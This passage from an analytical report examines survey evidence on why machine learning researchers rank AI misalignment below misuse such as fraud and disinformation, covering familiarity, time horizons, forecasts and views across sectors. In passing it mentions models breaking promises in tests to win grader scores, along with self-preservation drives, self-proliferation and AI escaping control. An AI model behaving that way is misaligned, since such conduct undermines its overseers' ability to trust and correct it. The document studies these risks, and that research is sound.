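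The availability heuristic would explain this result if overreliance is just easy to notice. Worries about false information ranked more consistently. Deliberate disinformation was third among the top concerns, chosen by 22.1%, and false or misleading information was fifth by severity when only people who knew the subject rated it.

Misalignment was outside the top five on both lists, so its rank can't come only from people who know nothing about it. But the specialists who rated it put the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment by 2030 at about 17% if governments and companies carry on as they are, compared with 12.8% for false information. People who choose to study a risk may rate it higher than others would, so the comparison doesn't show what an average researcher would conclude after studying both.

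O'Donovan and colleagues suggest another way knowledge could matter. They argue that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people close to a technology are more uncertain about it than people further away. A researcher who fixes a model's mistakes all day may find it hard to believe that a later model could outsmart everyone.

The idea is plausible, but their survey gives it little support. The researchers were much more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the public, which is the opposite of what the phrase suggests. Only 5% of them answered "don't know" when asked how companies should be allowed to use training data, compared with 25% of the British public in a separate survey.

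### How well do researchers know the misalignment argument?

Field has tested the second claim most directly. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. He also invited around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry.

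Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows how many respondents had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | | |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
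| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same intermediate goals, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| **Machine learning** | | |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which programs learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting which of two categories applies | 2% |
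| Markov random fields | A way to model how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |

The best-known figure from this survey is misleading. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and another 16% knew a little.

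The 63% is less surprising given that more than four in ten respondents were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a machine learning term from the theory of their own field. Researchers specialise, and many do without terms they don't need. A third were unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself, which is more striking because that is the name of the whole subject.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. Since 63% were unfamiliar with the term, at least 14% (51 + 63 − 100) must have accepted the idea without being familiar with its name.

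### The two clusters of views

Field asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements. He had used the AI model Claude to extract the statements from common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. The answers to five of them formed the two clusters he calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI.

| Statement | Cluster | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% |
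| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Tool | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | Agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

People who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. Those who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer safety terms.

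The clusters group opinions rather than people, though. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, so many respondents could still hold views from both clusters. At least 20% of respondents (43 + 77 − 100) thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still worth attention.

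Most researchers who are unfamiliar with the safety literature still worry about catastrophe. 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 40% (63 + 77 − 100) fell into both groups. However, the statement doesn't specify what would cause the catastrophe, so someone who fears only engineered viruses could strongly agree with it.

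### How strong is the link between familiarity and concern?

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). In the conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but this correlation doesn't justify that description.

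Only about 26 of the 111 respondents (23%) knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. About four of those 26 (15%) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents. Because the first group is so small, the percentages make this difference look more impressive than it is.

A few safety researchers could account for much of that difference. Their average answers are consistent with a group of seven, and their average on switching AI off was so low that none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, excluding them leaves 19 people who knew the term, of whom four (21%) agreed. The gap then shrinks from 26 percentage points to 20, which could be due to chance with so few people.

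AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample and asked how much thought respondents had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". By its definitions, "very little" meant that they couldn't remember thinking about the subject, "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times, and "a lot" that they had thought enough to have their own views. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which meant that the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

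Grace and colleagues found that the median chance given for extinction or a similar catastrophe was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. This supports a fairly weak link between thought and concern. The medians may exaggerate the link, because so many people give round numbers.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests a much stronger link, but its numbers can't all be right. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. In the next table, both groups have a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% also fits poorly with the whole sample, where only 38% answered 10% or more. For both figures to be correct, fewer than 3% of the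 people who had thought a moderate amount about the subject could have answered 10% or more.

The 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject is harder to explain if unfamiliarity accounts for the ranking. If researchers ranked misalignment low because they had never considered a catastrophe from AI, this group should have answered close to zero. But an answer of 5% may mean little from someone asked about extinction for the first time, and some of these people may have been thinking of misuse.

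A better test would compare how people who had thought a lot and people who had thought little rated the eleven scenarios. If familiarity matters, the gap between misuse and misalignment should be much smaller in the first group. Grace and colleagues have made their anonymised data public, so other researchers could check this without a new survey.

### Does learning about the argument change people's minds?

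The link between familiarity and concern doesn't show which causes the other. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, as Grace and colleagues caution about their own results. Something else might also cause both. For example, a researcher with friends in AI safety could pick up the field's vocabulary and worries from them.

People's views of AI risk may also depend on what they want from AI. In Field's survey, respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more strongly that people could always switch AI off (an average of 3.4 out of 5) than those who thought AGI should never be built (1.8). Someone eager for AGI may skip the literature on its dangers and prefer to believe it will be easy to control.

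An experiment can separate these causes by randomly assigning what each person learns. Field gave each respondent one of four short readings: Russell's argument about alignment, an older warning about several technologies, a dramatic account of AI progress in the near future, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

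Concern rose slightly, but Field couldn't distinguish any effect of the readings from chance. He takes this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with his other suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If researchers were sceptical mainly because they hadn't encountered the argument, Russell's version should have changed more minds. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, and each reading took under five minutes, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

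A longer introduction to the subject had a clearer effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, presented the case made in the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

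Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely without outside interference. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed in the same range for 54. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before the event.

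| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as the unfamiliarity claim predicts. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it means little.

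The event is still poor evidence about machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 were academics, in any subject, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was already in the 40% to 60% range, while AI Impacts' respondents had given 5% to a similar question. The study didn't test a comparable talk by a sceptic, which might have moved newcomers just as far the other way. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour listening to Soares, who later co-wrote the study.

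Kestin and Soares think the changes reflect real learning because people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the argument is right. The study also had no follow-up, so the changes may not have lasted.

Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and the risk estimates people gave before the event. This seems to contradict the AI Impacts result, but the difference may be due to who attended. People who know little about AI risk probably don't go to a lecture on it unless something already worries them. The newcomers who came were therefore likely to be more worried than most people who know equally little, which would hide any link in the wider population.

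Together, these results suggest that encountering the argument can increase concern, at least for a while and among people willing to listen. They don't show that it would lead researchers to rank misalignment above misuse, because learning how powerful AI could become may also increase fear of misuse.

### Is it reasonable to rank documented harms first?

Even if researchers rank familiar harms higher, they may be right to do so. A documented harm comes with evidence about what causes it, whom it hurts and which remedies work. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

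A statistical argument supports this preference. When an estimate is unreliable, a careful person moves it towards what is typical for similar cases:

corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × typical value, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is how much harm usually varies between technological dangers, and *e* is the likely error in the estimate. A less reliable estimate gets a smaller weight, *w*. In this invented example, the typical danger does 10 units of harm.

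| | Fraud | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harm | 30 | 60 |
| Likely error (*e*) | 5 | 30 |
| Corrected harm if dangers vary little (*s* = 10) | 26 | 15 |
| Corrected harm if dangers vary widely (*s* = 30) | 29 | 35 |

If most dangers do similar amounts of harm, the researcher should rank fraud first, even though her initial estimate for misalignment was twice as high. The better evidence on fraud would justify this ranking even if she knew no vivid stories about it. If a few dangers are far worse than the rest, as a pandemic is far worse than most accidents, misalignment stays first after the correction. The formula also assumes that harms follow a bell curve, which may make extreme harms seem rarer than they are.

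Past harm is also a poor guide to a disaster that only a more capable system could cause. Researchers seem to accept this for engineered viruses. 73% rated them a serious concern, although there is no record of AI helping someone release one. Anyone who ranks misalignment low only because it lacks a record would need to explain why the same rule doesn't apply to these viruses. One possible answer is that people have made biological weapons without AI, so part of the record already exists.

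The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, describes an "engineering approach" to AI safety that looks for problems that are already serious and problems that are minor now but likely to get worse. Fraud and false information belong in the first group. In 2023 a researcher could reasonably have left misalignment out of both groups, but models have since broken promises in tests to get a better score from an automated grader, so misalignment now belongs at least in the second. Those failures did little damage, so researchers who rank risks by the harm already done would still put fraud first.

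## Is the ranking a matter of time horizon?

Time horizon probably explains part of the ranking, but nobody has tested how much. In 2023, AI was already being used for fraud and false information, while many researchers thought AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by itself was decades away, so a question about the next thirty years favours existing harms. However, misalignment also ranks low when the question has no time limit. Researchers' predicted dates for advanced AI also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their worry about extinction did not increase.

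### Expecting a danger late and caring less about it

A researcher may rank a distant danger low because she expects it to arrive after the period the question covers, or because she gives harm less weight the further in the future it is, which economists call discounting.

Suppose two researchers in 2023 both see a 10% chance that misaligned AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. Anna expects it around 2070. She gives it a low rating when someone asks about the next thirty years, but would give it a high one if the question covered the whole century. Ben expects it around 2045, which is within the thirty years, but he discounts:

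weight = (1 − *d*)^*t*

Here *d* is the discount per year and *t* is the number of years until the harm. With *d* = 5%, a catastrophe 22 years away gets about a third of the weight it would get today. Asking about a longer period wouldn't change Ben's rating.

When a harm would kill many people, it is hard to defend giving it less weight only because it comes later. But Ben may have better reasons for giving it less priority. The danger might never arise, later researchers will know more about the systems involved, and safeguards designed now may not fit those systems. He could have these doubts about what work today can achieve and still care about people in 2045 as much as people now.

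Work on a distant danger may also need to start early. If adequate safeguards take twenty years to develop and the danger arrives in 2047, that work has to begin by 2027.

### Which dangers fell inside the thirty years?

The AI Impacts question about the eleven scenarios covered roughly 2023 to 2053. Whether powerful misaligned AI falls within that period depends on which of the survey's forecasts one uses. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to forecast high-level machine intelligence, which concerns tasks, and others to forecast the full automation of labour, which concerns occupations.

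The last two rows of the table are rough estimates. They assume that the catastrophe requires the milestone and follows soon after it, and that the total risk is 10%.

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| Chance by 2053 | 50–60% | 20–25% |
| Part of a 10% danger that falls before 2053 | 5–6% | 2–2.5% |

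A researcher who thinks about tasks would place at least half of the danger within the period, while one who thinks about occupations would place about a quarter there at most. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the difference. For instance, respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have predicted when companies would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be feasible.

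The format of the question matters too. When Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the combined answer was 17 years away, in 2040. When they named years and asked for the probability, the 50% point was 34 years away, in 2057. The end of the thirty-year period lies between the two. The published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

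Some researchers may fear only AI that far surpasses people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2047, such systems would probably come after 2053.

The order of the eleven scenarios fits the time-horizon explanation quite well. The two scenarios about misalignment and the two about near-full automation of labour seem to need much more capable AI than existed in 2023. They rank seventh, ninth, tenth and eleventh, for an average of 9.25. Six others were already happening or possible with 2023 technology: false information, manipulation of opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, bias and less contact between people. Their average rank is 4.

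This is probably the best evidence that time matters, but the late scenarios are also among the most drastic, so the list can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of severity. Engineered viruses, in fifth place, don't fit neatly into either group.

Respondents may not have applied the time limit strictly either. Of those who rated the scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless, 47% were seriously concerned, although the survey's forecast put the chance of full automation within the period at only 20–25%. The wording allows this, because a danger that arrives in 2070 can still deserve concern in 2040.

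### Does misalignment rank higher when the question covers more time?

If researchers rank misalignment lower mainly because they expect it to cause harm later, it should rank higher in surveys that ask about longer periods. Three surveys with different periods allow a rough comparison.

| Survey | Period covered | Where misalignment ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Five years | Outside the top five of 24 risks |
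| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Thirty years | 7th and 10th of 11 scenarios |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | No limit | Joint 9th, with 4.0% of answers |

There is no sign of a rise. The samples and questions differ too much for this to be strong evidence, but the UCL result is a problem for the late-arrival version. The UCL question has no end date, so Anna could have named misalignment. She would have left it out only because of discounting or for some reason unrelated to time.

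Even over the shortest period, to 2030, the specialists who rated misalignment for Saeri and colleagues gave it about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm, so they probably didn't consider it a distant problem. They also expected the risks that ranked above it to arrive soon. Dangerous capabilities had the highest expected severity. That mixed category includes deception and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself), so it covers part of what would be called misalignment in other surveys.

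AI Impacts came closer to a controlled test by randomly varying the period in its extinction question. The mean answer was 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% for the next 100 years. Taken at face value, respondents placed almost 90% of the danger within a century. The difference of 1.8 points is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Respondents therefore didn't regard extinction from AI as a matter for the distant future, but the answers don't show how much of the danger they expected before 2053, which a version limited to thirty years would have shown.

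### What faster progress does to each risk

Shorter timelines to advanced AI would not necessarily move misalignment up the ranking, because misuse may grow too. The best figures on this come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

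Forecasters considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe meant AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
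|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The catastrophe figures for 2030 are far below the 17% from the specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study, mostly because the threshold for catastrophe is much higher than the million deaths or $100 billion in losses used in that study.

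In these forecasts, the period a question covers makes a large difference to the estimated risk of catastrophes of this size. A question that ends in 2030 would leave out 90% of the risk to 2100 with rapid progress and 96% with slow progress. A thirty-year question, ending around 2050, would still capture about half of it in both cases.

Faster progress also makes misuse worse, but less steeply. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the experts expected losses to more than double by 2031 even if progress was slow. Many forecasters thought deepfakes and personalised messages would increase fraud. With rapid progress, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more.

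The panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian. China and Russia currently count as authoritarian. Without any assumption about the speed of AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian. Forecasters who expected more backsliding argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

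The catastrophe question covers any route by which AI directly causes the deaths, so it doesn't isolate misalignment. A terrorist's engineered plague, a war between automated armies and a takeover by a misaligned system would all count. The fivefold increase might therefore come mostly from misuse. The written reasons don't show whether it does, because both optimists and pessimists said that speed leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, and that applies to every kind of risk.

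The panel's views on smaller disasters are more informative about causes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate weaponization by people. An error in a power grid can happen without a malicious user, though it might be an ordinary malfunction rather than an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Experts therefore expected serious failures of AI systems fairly soon, which weakens the assumption that every risk except misuse is far away.

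It is also hard to say how likely the rapid scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that events had most closely followed that scenario. This is a forecast of how the panel will vote, not a 23% probability that the scenario will happen, because an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid.

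Even rapid AI progress would not necessarily change the ranking, because a researcher who ranks risks by likelihood would still put near-certain fraud above a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening by 2050.

### How far have the dates moved?

Mathematics is the clearest example of how far researchers misjudged the speed of progress. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that mathematicians selected in 2000. This meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could make it happen in under a year. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2050, 27 years away.

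A year later the date was, if anything, slightly further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median of about 2054 in AI Impacts' December 2024 round. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, were less cautious. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040.

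Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove another of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof came 24 years earlier than the 2023 forecast. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

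Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low. He had predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He had given a Millennium Prize problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027.

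Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and several concern mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers and progress has been especially fast. Forecasters did better on the economy, since most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. A researcher could accept the results in mathematics and still think AI that can escape human control is a long way off, because proving a theorem doesn't require acting in the world against opposition.

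Work on longer tasks is more relevant to that doubt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of an Anthropic model.

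The same experts still expected AGI fairly late. The question defined it as affordable AI that beats the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. These figures imply about a 55% chance of AGI by 2053 if it arrives this century, and so a little over 40% overall (0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44). Even in spring 2026, then, the panel thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after the period in the AI Impacts question. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it gave these answers before the mathematical results of the autumn.

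Other forecasters have moved much further. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

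The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

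They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The group has always expected faster progress than most researchers, though Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts so far. The group's dates are more than twenty years earlier than the LEAP median, so timelines have shortened far more for some experts than for others.

### Has concern about misalignment risen as the dates moved?

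If time horizon explains the ranking, researchers who start to expect advanced AI sooner should rank misalignment higher. Their concern about misuse may grow too, so their concern about misalignment has to grow more.

The estimates for 2053 suggest how large the change might be. Suppose a researcher now gives a 90% chance that the necessary AI will arrive by then, and still puts the total danger at 10%. The danger within the period is then 9%. That is less than double the earlier 5–6% if the researcher had been thinking about high-level machine intelligence, but about four times the earlier 2–2.5% if they had been thinking about full automation. The explanation therefore predicts a large change in the ranking only if many respondents had the later date, for full automation, in mind.

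Something close to this test took place between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, when ChatGPT and its successors appeared.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar through loss of control | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Gave 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 38% |
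| Wanted more priority for safety research | 68% | 70% |

The dates came much closer, but the answers about extreme dangers stayed level or fell. Although the 2023 survey included more conferences, Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

This result is weaker evidence against the time-horizon explanation than it appears. The questions about extremely bad outcomes had no time limit, so respondents who expected the same danger sooner had no reason to change their answers. Their estimates should rise only if they thought faster progress itself makes AI more dangerous. LEAP's experts thought so in 2026. The AI Impacts respondents either didn't share that view in 2023 or had become more optimistic for other reasons that offset it.

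The rise in concern between 2016 and 2022 is also hard to explain by dates alone. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, yet respondents came to rate Russell's problem as more important, harder and more valuable to work on. Something else, perhaps the growth of research on AI safety, must have raised their concern.

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from people who clearly connect speed with loss of control. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align an AI that can replace human researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". More than a thousand employees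 of AI companies made the same connection in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to slow automated AI research if necessary.

Christiano and the AI Futures Project worried about misalignment long before they shortened their AI timelines, and people sign a statement because they agree with it. These cases can show that some experts are persuaded that faster AI progress is a reason to worry about misalignment, but not that the average researcher has changed her ranking. The survey that Sandle describes reached a wider group, but its result on slowing development doesn't show whether the ranking has changed either.

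Researchers could use AI Impacts' public data from 2023 to partly test whether the ranking depends on time horizon. If the team assigned the questions independently, about 830 people both forecast high-level machine intelligence and rated the eleven scenarios (1,345 × 1,714 ÷ 2,778). The test would be whether those who expected it before 2040 rated misalignment closer to misuse than those who expected it after 2060. A difference would not show that expecting it sooner causes more concern about misalignment, since people who follow AI safety closely may be more likely to hold both views.

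Surveying the same people repeatedly could answer this better. LEAP already does this, and 264 of its experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026. Most changed their view of AI's future impact only a little, but 15% of all participants who answered both times raised their rating by more than one level on a ten-level scale. If LEAP also asked participants to rank misuse and misalignment before and after such a change, the answers would show whether the ranking changes with when they expect AI to advance.

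## Do company researchers and safety specialists rank the risks differently?

Safety specialists give much higher odds of catastrophe than other machine learning researchers do, and staff at the leading AI companies seem to take runaway progress more seriously than academics do. But there is little evidence that either group ranks misalignment above misuse. In a February 2026 survey, leaders of the safety field were more eager to increase resources for stopping people from using AI to seize power than for stopping AI from seizing power on its own.

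Company researchers and safety specialists matter here because the two large surveys may have missed them. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so their ranking could reflect academic views that company researchers don't share.

### Sector and gender in the UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL found only a few small differences between sectors. Among researchers in firms, 7% named hype as their greatest worry and 9% named jobs, compared with 4% and 7% of other researchers. Almost nobody in a firm named environmental damage, while 2% of university researchers did. Researchers in firms were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

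These differences would barely change the ranking. If half of the sample had worked in firms, hype would have risen from about 5% to 5.5% of answers and jobs from 7% to 8%.

O'Donovan and colleagues mention no difference between sectors on alignment or existential risk. They had about 3,700 answers, at most 23% from firms, so a gap of roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points on alignment would have been statistically significant. If they tested for a gap and found none, company staff can't have been much more worried about alignment than academics. In the whole sample, misuse ranked ahead of alignment by about 14 points.

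The questions about training data help test for self-interest, because companies save money if they can train on other people's work without asking. In the UCL survey, 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of those working in the AI industry supported complete freedom to train on public data, compared with 20% of the British public. If working for a company has so little effect on people's views about an issue that affects its profits, it probably has little effect on how they rank fraud and misalignment.

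Gender made a clearer difference on bias, which was the greatest worry of 8% of women and 4% of men. Women were also more likely to want regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, although almost everyone wanted this. The result fits the team's prediction that marginalised groups of researchers would have different priorities. Women may worry more about bias because they are more often its victims, as when recruitment software rejects female applicants, or because more of them study it.

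Only 18% of the respondents were women. With equal numbers of men and women, bias would have received about 6% of the answers instead of 4.5%, enough to move it from eighth place to fifth if nothing else changed. The survey probably understates concern about bias, but the shortage of women doesn't explain why misalignment ranks below misuse.

A larger weakness of the sector results is that "firms" covers every kind of business, so a bank's fraud-detection team counts the same as a laboratory building the most capable models. Staff at the few leading companies could hold very different views without visibly affecting the average.

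### Interviews about automating AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews that did include people from the leading companies. Field, who also ran the 2025 survey on familiarity with safety concepts, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a leading company, which the paper defines as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, and four had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

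The interviews were about AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system could help design its successor, which would be even better at designing the next one. If this process sped up with every step and no longer needed people, it would be what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 16 of the 25 weren't academics, so at least four of the nine academics must have agreed. The table shows their reasons.

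| Concern about automated AI research | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| It makes every other AI risk worse | 18 |
| AI develops faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Whoever gets there first gains lasting power | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure overrides safety | 3 |

The 20 interviewees were not choosing misalignment over misuse, since faster research could worsen both. It could give a government better surveillance tools, and it could produce systems whose goals nobody has had time to check. One interviewee said of automated research, "It just speeds up other threat models." The second concern in the table is close to misalignment, but it also covers laws and institutions that fall behind, which would make misuse easier.

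The paper's abstract lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the count of six doesn't support this. Some interviewees expected conditions that would favour it. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only four expected a public release.

The sample also favours people who take the subject seriously. Field invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven of them had published on the subject, and eight had taken part in conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models. Field found the other ten through recommendations and through contacts from a fellowship in AI safety. The interviewees had also been discussing automated research for most of an hour when he asked how it compared with other risks. The 20 out of 25 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers in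 general would agree.

### Why do companies and universities disagree?

Interviewees split most clearly over explosive growth. Most of the company researchers thought steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do so.

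The two groups' views overlapped, though. Sixteen of the 25 people expressed some doubt about explosive growth, including at least seven who worked outside universities. One company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe, while one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

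Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, gives three explanations that interviewees offered for the split.

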